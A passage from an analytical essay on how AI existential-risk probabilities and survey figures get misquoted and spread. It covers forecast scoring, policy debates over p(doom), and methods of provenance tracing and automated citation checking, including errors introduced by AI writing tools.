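Repeating or rechecking a measurement can also reveal errors in the method. In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its calculations, corrected the published horizons and recorded the change on the same page. People who had copied the old numbers may never see the correction, but anyone who returns to the page will. Amodei gave no calculation for his 25 percent figure, so there is none to recheck.

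## Does the comparison hold when the number is a forecast?

Someone who takes forecasts like Amodei's seriously could object that the comparison with zombie statistics does not apply. Singer and Marcoux could refute popular numbers because they had something to count, but human extinction has never happened, so there is no record to check a forecast against. On this view, a p(doom) can't be a zombie because nobody can refute it, and calling it a woozle is unfair because nobody could have gathered the missing evidence.

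The objection holds for claims about the risk itself, but Tegmark, Chen and the others who misreported AI risk figures mostly got a different kind of claim wrong.

### Two claims that share a number

"Half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent" describes survey answers, which anyone with the data can count, whereas "The risk is 10 percent" is a claim about the future. Gizmodo's headline about a 5 percent chance of extinction shows how easily a writer can turn the first kind of claim into the second.

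Some forecasts can be checked as time passes. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. One unlikely outcome is weak evidence of a bad forecast, but across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened and experts 24.6 percent. This suggests that both groups expected slower progress.

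Probability forecasts can be scored only over many events, by checking, for example, whether about one in ten of those given a 10 percent chance occur. Extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to score the forecasts. An indirect approach would be to trust the long-range estimates of people who did well on short-range questions. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the scores don't show whose estimates of extinction to prefer.

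Logic can reveal some errors in forecasts before the outcome is known. Someone who gives extinction a higher chance within ten years than within a hundred has contradicted themselves, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

### Forecasts that people garbled before anyone could score them

Writers on education have long claimed that 65 percent of the jobs today's schoolchildren will do have not been invented yet. Cathy Davidson helped popularize the figure in a 2011 book. Davidson (2017) explains in *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet?* that she found it in a book by the futurist Jim Carroll and followed his citation to an Australian website. When she later tried to contact the researchers, the website and the government council behind it no longer existed. She stopped using the number in about 2012. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives,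 a think tank, reported that Davidson's footnote cited a US Department of Labor study, which made the claim more credible, but that the study does not contain the figure.

All of this could be discovered before the schoolchildren grew up. The BBC also made a rough check by comparing past and present job titles, and found that at most a third of today's jobs were new. Davidson doubts that a job title is the same thing as a job, and guesses that nearly 100 percent of jobs have changed. The forecast's outcome, like that of p(doom), therefore has no agreed definition. EdTech Books' *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"* asks why the claim still circulates after several debunkings, and names the OECD among the organisations that have used a version of it.

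In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London under Neil Ferguson estimated that more than 500,000 people in Britain could die of Covid-19 over two years if the government took no measures. The Ferret, a Scottish news site, checked a graphic that presented this as Ferguson's prediction and rated it misleading because it left out the condition. The same omission led people on social media to accuse Ferguson of retracting an alarmist forecast when he testified that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. National Review pointed out that the original paper included scenarios with lockdowns and totals below 20,000, and that Britain had since chosen to contain the virus aggressively. The 500,000 estimate can't be tested because Britain did take measures, but comparing the two retellings with the paper shows that both were wrong.

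A forecast of job losses went through a similar change. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at "high risk" of automation. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* traced most of the alarming headlines about robots and jobs to this one study, so a reader who takes the headlines as separate findings is double-counting. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, later tried to debunk the forecast. Its *Oops* (2022) restates it as 47 percent of jobs that "would likely be eliminated" within 20 years, and says after nine years that this did not happen. But a job can be at high risk of automation and still exist, and 11 of the 20 years remained. Employment figures can refute ITIF's version, but they are much weaker evidence about Frey and Osborne's estimate.

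In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the experts had not given that probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23 percent while giving rapid progress almost no chance. According to an update under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then changed its report to match the question. The critic could find this error from the questionnaire alone, without waiting five years for the outcome.

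### Do the numbers borrow their objectivity?

Bareis and colleagues hold that scenarios of AI escaping human control can be neither proven nor disproven, and that people can judge only how plausible they are. Putting a number on such a scenario hides this. They borrow the phrase "technologies of distance" for figures that look impartial because they seem not to depend on who produced them, and they argue that such a figure turns its author into an "expert" who can calculate the future. When a paper states that a measure would cut the risk by a given percentage, readers also infer that someone ought to take that measure.

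The older cases support the part about authority. Ahmadjian's 8 percent figure for lichens reached 76 journal articles, and a remark that lichens cover a good deal of land would hardly have spread as far. But Bareis and colleagues studied papers, not readers, so the effect on readers is their interpretation. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15 percent p(doom) as optimistic, which bewildered experts. Putting a number on a reassuring view also makes it seem more objective. Yann LeCun's "below 0.01 percent" sounds more precise than Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, but it is based on no more measurements of extinction.

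The review doesn't mention that numbers make forecasts easier to compare. Hubinger and Hinton gave percentages and time periods, so a reader can see that they disagree and roughly by how much. A reader can't tell from Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all" whether he is more or less worried than either of them.

The review also concludes that uncontrolled AI is better described as a "wishful worry" than as a plausible future that policymakers should prioritise. That conclusion depends on a separate argument from its criticism of the numbers, which is that most of the 81 papers ignore limits on chips, money and physics. Those limits are real, but METR measured faster progress in 2025, so the limits had not yet slowed progress on the tasks METR tests.

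### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), object to governments restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download, on the basis of a probability that the governments can't justify to the people affected. They don't object to forecasting itself.

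They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate the size that would cause one. There is no comparable theory of technology and government.
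- **Judgement.** A forecaster with a good record can ask for trust without explaining the estimate.

They think judgement fails as well, because the estimates are so far apart. In the XPT, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and the lowest quarter gave values too small to see on the chart.

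A track record also cannot show who overestimates rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of ranking the better forecaster higher.

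That number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, the luck they share would cancel out. The better forecaster's average lead would be about 0.000025 points per question, with a variance of about the same size, so the number of questions needed would be roughly:

1.645² ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 108,000

This is about a thousand times fewer, but still far more than anyone has answered, so their conclusion stands.

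Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gave 0 percent to an event that happened, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of a range. Worried people may also be more likely to take up this kind of forecasting. Both would inflate the estimates. In a footnote, they leave out reasons for underestimation because, they argue, those who want restrictive policies carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high. The tournament has since given a reason to suspect that they are too low. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised readers who put any stock in the estimates to prefer the superforecasters', but the superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress turned out to be less accurate than the experts'.

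Kefauver's gambling figure fits their argument best, since the gap between the two numbers his committee heard should have warned everyone that nobody knew the true figure. Singer's essay is a precedent on the other side. His inputs were guesses too, but they settled the question because his margin was so wide, so how accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision.

### Grace's reply

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace defends the survey but calls its forecasts rough estimates, and thinks the right response is usually urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact values. She gives two reasons to collect them. First, people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if it were true, and the survey answers show that it is false. Second, governments have to guess how large a technology's benefits and harms will be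 when they decide to hurry it along or regulate it, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Her point about worried researchers is the best supported claim in the dispute, because it concerns opinions, which a survey can measure. Even on the least alarming version of the 2023 question, 38 percent of respondents, or about 1,000 of the 2,778, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If every researcher who ignored the survey were unconcerned, there would still be about 1,000 worried researchers, but the claim that *most* researchers are worried would be false.

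Policy does already rest on guesses, but that doesn't show that these particular guesses are good. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and said researchers need funding to assess each risk properly. Grace asks for much the same analysis, so they disagree mainly about whether the rough answers are worth publishing first. The XPT gives Grace some support, since its participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, and it was scored on short-range questions.

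The wording of a question can also change the answers enormously. Grace reports an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which a group of respondents first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. She doubts that this undermines her survey, because to her knowledge researchers have seen the effect only once, and respondents who meant a tiny number would more naturally have entered 0 or 1 percent than 5. She also notes that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are fair points, but researchers can't test the two wordings as they would for an ordinary quantity, by comparing both sets of answers with the truth.

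### When a rough number is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They still disagree with Grace about costly measures. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to their essay that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. She discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in the answer.

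A calculation with invented figures shows where the estimates matter. Suppose that a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the probability of the catastrophe is above:

$10 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 0.1) = 0.1 percent

The median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both support the rule, although their estimates differ eightfold. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold for supporting it would rise to 10 percent. Both medians are below that, so only the more worried experts would support it. A government could therefore adopt the cheaper rule without deciding whose estimate is right, but not the $1 trillion one.

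The method fails if someone assigns an almost unlimited value to all the people who might ever live, because even the tiniest probability then justifies any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile.

### Which mechanisms need a known truth?

For each way in which a figure can mislead, the test is what someone would have to know in order to prove it.

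| Mechanism | What a checker needs | Can anyone show it for a forecast of extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost conditions | The original wording | Yes |
| Quotation error, citation diversion | The source and the citing text | Yes |
| Citation transmutation | The source's "may" or "if" | Yes |
| Citation bias | The other estimates a writer could have quoted | Yes, if the list is fair |
| Double-counting | Where each estimate came from | Partly, since people rarely record who influenced them |
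| Amplification | Which sources contain data on the claim | Only for claims about what people think |
| Survival after refutation | A refutation | Only for claims about who gave which number |

Survival after refutation is the only part of the comparison that needs a settled answer, and for AI risk figures that answer can be about whether the figure is correctly attributed. The claim that Coxon put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10 percent is false, and it will be a zombie statistic if writers keep repeating it after a correction. Hubinger's own estimate can't become one in that way. New evidence could make it look foolish or far-sighted, which would be a reason to revise the forecast but wouldn't refute it.

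The concept of amplification applies less well to forecasts. Greenberg could tell papers with data from papers without, but no paper contains data on how often AI causes extinction. Every citation of a p(doom) would therefore count as amplification, and the term would no longer distinguish careful authors from careless ones. It still works for claims about what researchers think, because AI Impacts has surveyed them and a columnist who quotes Tegmark has not.

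Showing how a belief spread doesn't show that it is wrong. Greenberg acknowledged that many information cascades in medicine rest on sound data. Researchers could likewise have picked up their fears of AI from one another and still be right.

### What a misquotation reveals about the risk

Showing that someone misquoted a figure reveals almost nothing about the size of the risk. Bayes' rule makes the reason explicit. A reader who learns of a misquotation should update like this:

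new odds of high risk = old odds × (chance of the misquotation if the risk is high ÷ chance of it if the risk is low)

A careless journalist might drop "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from a sentence to save space. This is about equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, so the omission doesn't change the odds that it is.

A reader who learns that a risk figure was misreported should reverse only the part of the change in their estimate that depended on the errors. Suppose someone put the risk at 3 percent, heard that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction, and moved to 6. The survey behind that claim, reported correctly, still shows that many researchers are worried, so the new estimate belongs somewhere between 3 and 6 percent. Dropping to 1 percent would be a mistake, because an error in an argument for danger is not evidence of safety.

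Ferguson's critics made this mistake when they took his supposed retraction as proof that he had exaggerated the threat from the virus. Worried people can make the same mistake. Juurlink's group showed that doctors had no good evidence for calling addiction rare, but showing that it was common took studies of patients on long-term opioids. Similarly, Sundin's 4 percent figure for the response rate was false, but that doesn't make the survey representative. When researchers did learn the true size of something, they used other evidence, such as the national survey that undercut Gelles's 55 percent.

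A misquotation can matter a little, because readers have reason to trust an advocate's other claims less if that person turns out to have altered several figures. But trusting a claim less means giving it less weight, and a claim with no weight leaves the estimate unchanged.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the crude form of the mistake, but they go beyond their evidence in one place. They argue that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, then write that restricting AI development is likely to increase it, and promise the argument in a later essay. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, objected that if forecasts of the risk are unreliable, so is a confident forecast of what restrictions would do to it. He accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

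## Would provenance tracing and citation audits work for AI risk figures?

A checker can use documents and recordings to show that someone altered or misattributed an AI risk figure, even without knowing how dangerous AI is. Provenance tracing means following a number back through its sources to its origin, as Moeller tried to do with the claim that girls reinvest 90 percent of their income. A citation audit systematically checks whether cited sources support the claims attributed to them, as in the count of articles that cited the Porter and Jick letter. Both methods developed around books and journals, but people mostly repeat AI risk figures in talks, podcasts, news stories and posts.

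### Tracing one claim

Greenberg's study of the muscle disease suggests a procedure that one person can follow for a single number:

1. Fix the exact claim. Write it as one sentence that gives the population, the denominator, the question asked, the outcome, the time span and the source.
2. Collect every statement of the claim, including those that dispute it, with the date and the exact words.
3. Label each source as data, review or comment. A data source produced the number, a review summarises data, and a comment uses the number to make a point.
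4. Label each citation as supporting, critical or altered. "Altered" can go with either of the other labels, since critics garble numbers too.
5. Work out who copied from whom, and find the first statement with each change of wording.

Labelling takes judgement and even trained people disagree, so a second person should label the same citations without seeing the first person's labels. In *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled 1,444 citations as accurate, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. Their agreement was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

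The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction is a good test case. The first step is to state the claim in full. In the summer of 2022, at least half of 162 researchers gave a chance of 10 percent or more that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The claim has no time span because the question didn't specify one.

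The second step finds the New York Times essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, and the TIME article by Tegmark (2023), *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. It also finds Futurism, a technology news site that passed Tegmark's sentence on to its own readers. A short audit of six records looks like this:

| Record | Kind of source | Relies on | Citation | Change of wording |
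|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, survey page | Data | Its own survey | None | None |
| Grace, announcement | Review | The survey | Supporting | Disempowerment appears only in footnotes |
| Harari and colleagues | Comment | The survey | Supporting, altered | 162 people became "over 700"; loss of control became AI in general |
| Tegmark | Comment | "A recent survey" | Supporting, altered | Loss of control became AI in general; disempowerment is gone |
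| Futurism | Comment | Tegmark | Supporting | None since Tegmark |
| Sundin | Comment | The survey | Critical, altered | The survey's design became a 4 percent response rate |

Only one of the six records contains data, which would be a warning sign in medical literature. But this claim is about how people answered one survey, so checking the survey's own page can settle it.

Futurism quoted Tegmark word for word, so a checker who compared the two articles would find no error. The error came in one step earlier. A citation audit that compares each text only with the source it names will pass a false claim whenever people copy it accurately, so auditors need to trace each claim back to its original source.

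The earliest change came from AI Impacts itself. Someone who read the main text of Grace's announcement but not its footnotes would confirm that the question was about extinction.

The labels miss some changes. An online bibliography summarises Tegmark's article as saying that half of AI researchers "acknowledge" a 10 percent or greater probability. The number and the outcome match the article, but "acknowledge" presents the researchers' estimates as fact.

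Defining the exact claim before tracing it also keeps similar claims out of the table. IFLScience, a science news site, reported that the "mean prediction" for extinction or similar disempowerment in the 2023 survey was 5 percent. That was the median, and the mean was 16.2 percent. This error makes the mean look about a third as high as it was, and it belongs in a separate trace of the 2023 survey. Writers can avoid such errors and still be brief. An otherwise hostile article in Scientific American correctly stated that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more.

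### Talks, posts and remarks without a source

Greenberg could search PubMed and be fairly confident that he had found nearly every English-language paper on his claim. No index covers podcasts, conference stages, newsletters and social media. An auditor can therefore prove that a particular headline gave Hubinger's estimate the wrong deadline, but can't say what share of headlines did. A percentage calculated from examples found by searching for mistakes would be unreliable. An auditor could instead choose the sample before reading it, for example every article in a news database that named Hubinger within a week of his post. That would give a valid error rate, though only for those outlets.

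Speakers also rarely name their source. In 2023, anyone who knew the field could match Tegmark's "a recent survey" to AI Impacts' survey, but someone reading it today has to guess the year. Journals at least print reference lists, even if some of the references are wrong.

News articles mix original and secondhand evidence in a way that scientific papers seldom do. The Axios article on Hubinger's post repeats estimates by Hinton, Musk and Hubinger, so it is a secondary source for those. But Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate to Axios, so Axios is the original source for that number. An auditor of AI risk figures therefore has to label each statement separately, whereas Greenberg could mostly label whole papers.

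Original sources also disappear. People delete posts and rewrite web pages, and when Davidson looked for the researchers behind the 65 percent figure for future jobs, their website no longer existed. An auditor should save a copy of every page at the start of the audit.

In other respects, AI figures are easier to trace than medical ones. They are recent, posts are timestamped, and most of the speakers are alive to answer questions. By contrast, only a student who happened to remember Ahmadjian's seminar could be asked where he got his 8 percent figure for lichens.

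Tracing goes fastest when the trail ends in a written report. During 2025 many commentators repeated that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail. The podcaster Robert Wiblin went back to the report from MIT that they were relying on. It found that 80 percent of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool, and that a quarter of those that had done so reported success within six months, by a demanding standard. The probable origin of the 95 percent is then easy to see:

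0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Five percent of all the companies had succeeded, and the other 95 percent included the 80 percent that never tried. Among companies that ran a pilot, 75 percent had no reported success. Dropping this denominator made AI look weaker than the report did. According to Wiblin, the 95 percent figure helped set off a fall in technology shares.

### Labels that authors could add

Auditors would have less to do if authors recorded what each citation was for. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) proposes a machine-readable vocabulary for this, with 23 relationships between a citing work and a cited one. An author can mark that a paper uses another paper's data, or that it confirms, qualifies, critiques or refutes the other paper, or merely cites it for information. Other terms classify the cited work, for example as a research paper, review, news item, blog entry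 or presentation. Nearly everything in the table of six records could go into this format.

Shotton gave Greenberg's network as an example of why such data would be valuable. The vocabulary would have made amplification easier to spot. If authors had marked which works they took data from, a search for that label would have found the few papers with experiments among the hundreds that repeated the claim.

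CiTO would do less about misquotation, because its labels record what an author meant to do. It has no label for "cites this work while changing what it says", and no author would choose one. Those who cited a critique as support for the Hawthorne effect would have labelled the citation in good faith, though many might have chosen "cites for information" because they only needed a reference for the term.

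Micropublications are a more ambitious scheme. Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, objected that earlier formats recorded statements without their evidence, so nobody could trace a claim through the literature to an experiment. A micropublication needs only a statement and the name of whoever made it, but it can also include the data, methods, supporting citations and any challenges.

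The difference between the two forms would show readers which AI risk figures have data behind them. A full micropublication of the survey claim would contain the question's wording, the 162 answers, how AI Impacts chose whom to ask, Sundin's objections and AI Impacts' reply. One for Amodei's 25 percent would contain only a sentence and a name.

Neither scheme has changed how most people write. Clark and colleagues had already noted that earlier experiments, such as machine-readable abstracts, faltered because authors have little incentive to do more than publish and because the tools were poor. An ordinary reference list in 2026 still doesn't show why the author cited each work. If scientists, whose careers depend on citations, won't fill in such labels, podcast guests and columnists are even less likely to.

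### Can software check the citations?

Unless authors label their citations, software has to work out from the prose which claim each citation is meant to support. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program that checks citations in four stages. It finds the sentences with citations, downloads the cited papers, picks out the relevant passages and has a language model judge whether they support the sentence. The possible verdicts are "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" and "not enough information".

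On eight real manuscripts with 145 citations, RefVerifier's verdict matched a human reader's 71 percent of the time. The reader appears to have judged 118 of the citations supported, so a program that labeled every citation "supported" would have done better, matching 81 percent of the time, though it would have caught no errors. Most of RefVerifier's disagreements with the reader were false alarms. It labeled 25 of the 118 supported citations, or about 21 percent, "partially supported."

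A program that approved every citation would also score well in other literatures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, mention two manual counts. In one, 81.2 percent of 3,347 citations in psychology journals were accurate, and in the other, a quarter of 250 citations in journals such as *Nature* and *Science* were wrong.

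Researchers therefore often use a score called macro F1, which does not reward a program for ignoring rare errors. For each label they calculate precision (the share of the program's uses of the label that were right) and recall (the share of cases deserving the label that received it), and combine them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. If 80 percent of citations are accurate and a program labels all of them "accurate", it scores 0.89 for that label and zero for "slightly wrong" and "seriously wrong", an average of about 0.30.

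He and colleagues tested 18 programs in this way on 144 citations from information science. The best fully automatic result was 0.69. The same model reached 0.75 when people prepared the claims and selected the evidence, so most of the remaining errors came from the judgement itself or from the human labels, which may also be wrong.

Vague claims are hard for both people and software to check. The improvement that He and colleagues proposed resembles the first step of a trace. Before searching for evidence, a language model rewrites the citing sentence to include only what the cited paper has to support, make that paper the subject, and list each claim. All 18 programs did better with evidence found this way, by about 0.1 on average.

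Programs have scored higher, but on easier tests. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7 out of 100 for a program that reads the abstract first and opens the full text only when its confidence is low. It used only the abstract in two-thirds of cases. But language models wrote the false claims in that test, and Mocan and colleagues found that obvious negations in those claims inflated their own program's score. A check that stops at the abstract can also miss a condition that appears only in the text or the footnotes.

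Software has most trouble with partially supported claims, and many AI risk figures belong in that category. On a set of biomedical citations with human labels, RefVerifier's accuracy was 72 percent if "partially supported" counted as supported, and 32 percent if it counted as not enough information. The scores differ so much because the program rated so many citations "partially supported". A writer who drops "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from the survey question makes a partially supported claim, as did many people who retold Hubinger's post.

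Careful readers could disagree about whether a sentence in Mocan and colleagues' own introduction is partially supported or wrong. It states that the muscle-disease claim Greenberg studied gained authority through repeated citation "without underlying data". Four of the papers supporting the claim did contain data from patients, though Greenberg thought the data weak.

Obtaining the sources is also difficult. RefVerifier got the full text of only 57.6 percent of 992 references, mostly because of paywalls. The rate was 86 percent in computer science and 35 percent in biomedicine. AI researchers post most of their papers freely, so their work is easier to check. But the program looks for citation markers, and a phrase like "a recent survey showed" has none, so it would find nothing to check in most of the articles that spread the claim about half of AI researchers.

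A language model may be more useful for filling in the table than for giving the verdict. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86 to 98 percent accuracy. An auditor could use a model to extract the population, the denominator and the other four details from every retelling, and then compare the entries in each column. If errors were independent and each detail were 92 percent accurate, about 61 percent of the rows would have no mistakes (0.92^6). A person would still have to check each row where the wording seems to change. Stronger models than any in these tests came out during 2026 and should do better.

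### An AI safety reference that publishes its checks

Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety, already runs software of this kind on itself. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* lists the results of comparing each record with one or more outside sources. The records include publications and facts about organisations, such as annual expenses. The totals changed between two dates in spring 2026:

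| | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,300 | 10,239 |
| Confirmed | 8,618 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| With issues | 2,451 (20%) | 1,363 (13%) |
| Impossible to verify | 1,231 (10%) | 1,314 (13%) |
| Dead links among those | 38 | 265 |
| Published "accuracy rate" | 96% | 98% |

The accuracy rate is much higher than the confirmed share because it has a different denominator. The site divides the confirmed records by those that were confirmed, contradicted or outdated. For April that is:

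8,618 ÷ (8,618 + 384 + 22) ≈ 96 percent

This calculation omits the 1,231 records that the software could not verify and another 2,045 with lesser problems, most of which presumably match their source only in part. If those partial matches count as inaccurate and the unverifiable records are still left out, the rate is 78 percent for April and 85 percent for May. Longterm Wiki prints the formula beside the number, which is more than most publishers do. But someone who copied "96 percent accurate" without the formula would create a mutant statistic, because readers could not tell which records it leaves out.

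The improvement from April to May is also hard to interpret because the number of records fell by about 2,000. The site may have corrected its errors, removed the faulty records or changed what it counts. Longterm Wiki had seven times as many dead links in May as in April, which shows how quickly the evidence for an online claim can disappear or become unreachable to software.

Publishing the failures is still useful because readers can examine the 141 records that the software flagged as contradicted in May. But the totals don't include an error rate for the checker. If its false alarms are as common as RefVerifier's, many of the partial matches are probably sound.

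### Errors that language models add

The same technology also puts new errors into the literature. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper, and the journal then asked about one of the references. According to *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026), the tool had silently inserted a nonexistent source.

Topaz and his colleagues then audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they found at least one invented reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The team used AI to help separate invented references from real ones with odd formatting.

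The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the audit could not establish the cause. Practical Neurology reports that the team also named deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, as possible causes. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. The team estimated how many flagged references were truly fake, but not how many fakes the system missed, so the real rate is probably higher.

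Invented references are nevertheless much rarer than misquoted ones. The team found 4,046 fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8 percent of quotations, or about one in 12, contain serious errors, meaning the source doesn't support the claim. Even if the audit missed nine fakes out of ten, these errors would be about 200 times as common as invented references. They are also harder to notice, because a reader who looks up the reference finds a real paper.

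Because fake references are rare, it is hard to catch them automatically without also rejecting many real ones. *CiteAudit* (2026) tested language models on 3,586 real references and 2,500 invented ones, and found that most models either let too many fakes through or rejected too many real references. Suppose a better program caught every fake and wrongly rejected only 1 percent of real references. On that test, 36 of its 2,536 alarms would be false. On the 97.1 million references in Topaz's audit, it would reject about 971,000 real references along with the 4,046 fakes, so more than 99 percent of its alarms would be false.

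Chatbots and AI search tools make a subtler error when they cite a real source for a statement that goes beyond it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues, in which 50 to 90 percent of the answers from seven language models contained something their cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. The share of answers affected can be higher because an answer counts if even one statement lacks support. If each of five statements independently has a 30 percent chance of being unsupported, about 83 percent of answers will contain at least one (1 − 0.7^5).

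The same paper describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation in an AI answer is therefore weak evidence that the source contains the claim. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the odds of extinction may get a sentence from Tegmark's article with a link to AI Impacts' survey.

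In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, the legal scholar Eldar Haber argues that such errors become accepted through reuse. Professionals may defer to a polished AI text before any person has endorsed it, unlike in the information cascades that Greenberg described. In May 2025 a White House commission on health published a report with invented sources, probably generated by AI. The errors were first described as "formatting issues", and a revised report followed.

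People can distort figures about AI's mistakes without using AI. Retraction Watch and several other outlets reported that invented references had increased 12-fold. The share of papers containing them rose about tenfold (2,828 ÷ 277 ≈ 10.2), so the 12-fold figure presumably counts references instead of papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* dated the 12-fold increase to 2023 through 2025, but the rate for papers rose only about sixfold over that period. The article also called the research letter a systematic review, which is a much stricter kind of study.

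Another figure from the audit has two versions. Bove reports that publishers had not retracted 98.4 percent of the papers with fake references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent remained "without correction". This is a stronger claim, because a journal can correct a reference list without retracting the paper.

### What an audit costs, and what it can settle

Running the software is cheap and quick. He and colleagues estimate about 1.2 cents per citation, or roughly $120 for 10,000 citations, and RefVerifier took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript. The expense is in the human reading afterwards, since both teams intend their programs to assist a person who makes the final decision.

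If 17 percent of 10,000 citations contain errors, in line with Baethge and Jergas's average, a program that catches 70 percent of the errors and raises false alarms on 21 percent of the sound citations would flag about 2,930 citations for someone to read. About 1,740 of those would be sound.

| | Citations |
|---|---|
| Errors that the program flags | 1,190 |
| Sound citations that it flags | 1,743 |
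| Errors that it misses | 510 |

At ten minutes per citation, reading the 2,933 flagged ones takes about 490 hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for all 10,000. The program saves more than two-thirds of the work but misses 30 percent of the errors. That might suit a journal publisher, but it is a poor tradeoff for someone who needs to know whether one particular number is right.

For AI risk figures, the second situation is more common. Public debate relies on perhaps a few dozen numbers, and most of those from surveys and tests have original documents that anyone can open. Someone could work through the six records on the survey claim in an afternoon. Collecting every retelling would take far longer, but a complete collection matters only for claims about how common an error is. An auditor can establish what the survey asked, and show that Tegmark's sentence differs from it, without one.

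Mocan and colleagues distinguish checking a citation from checking a fact. A verdict of "supported" from their program means only that the named source backs the statement, whatever other evidence shows. An article that correctly cites Larson for the 8 percent lichen figure would therefore pass, as would a column that quotes Tegmark exactly.

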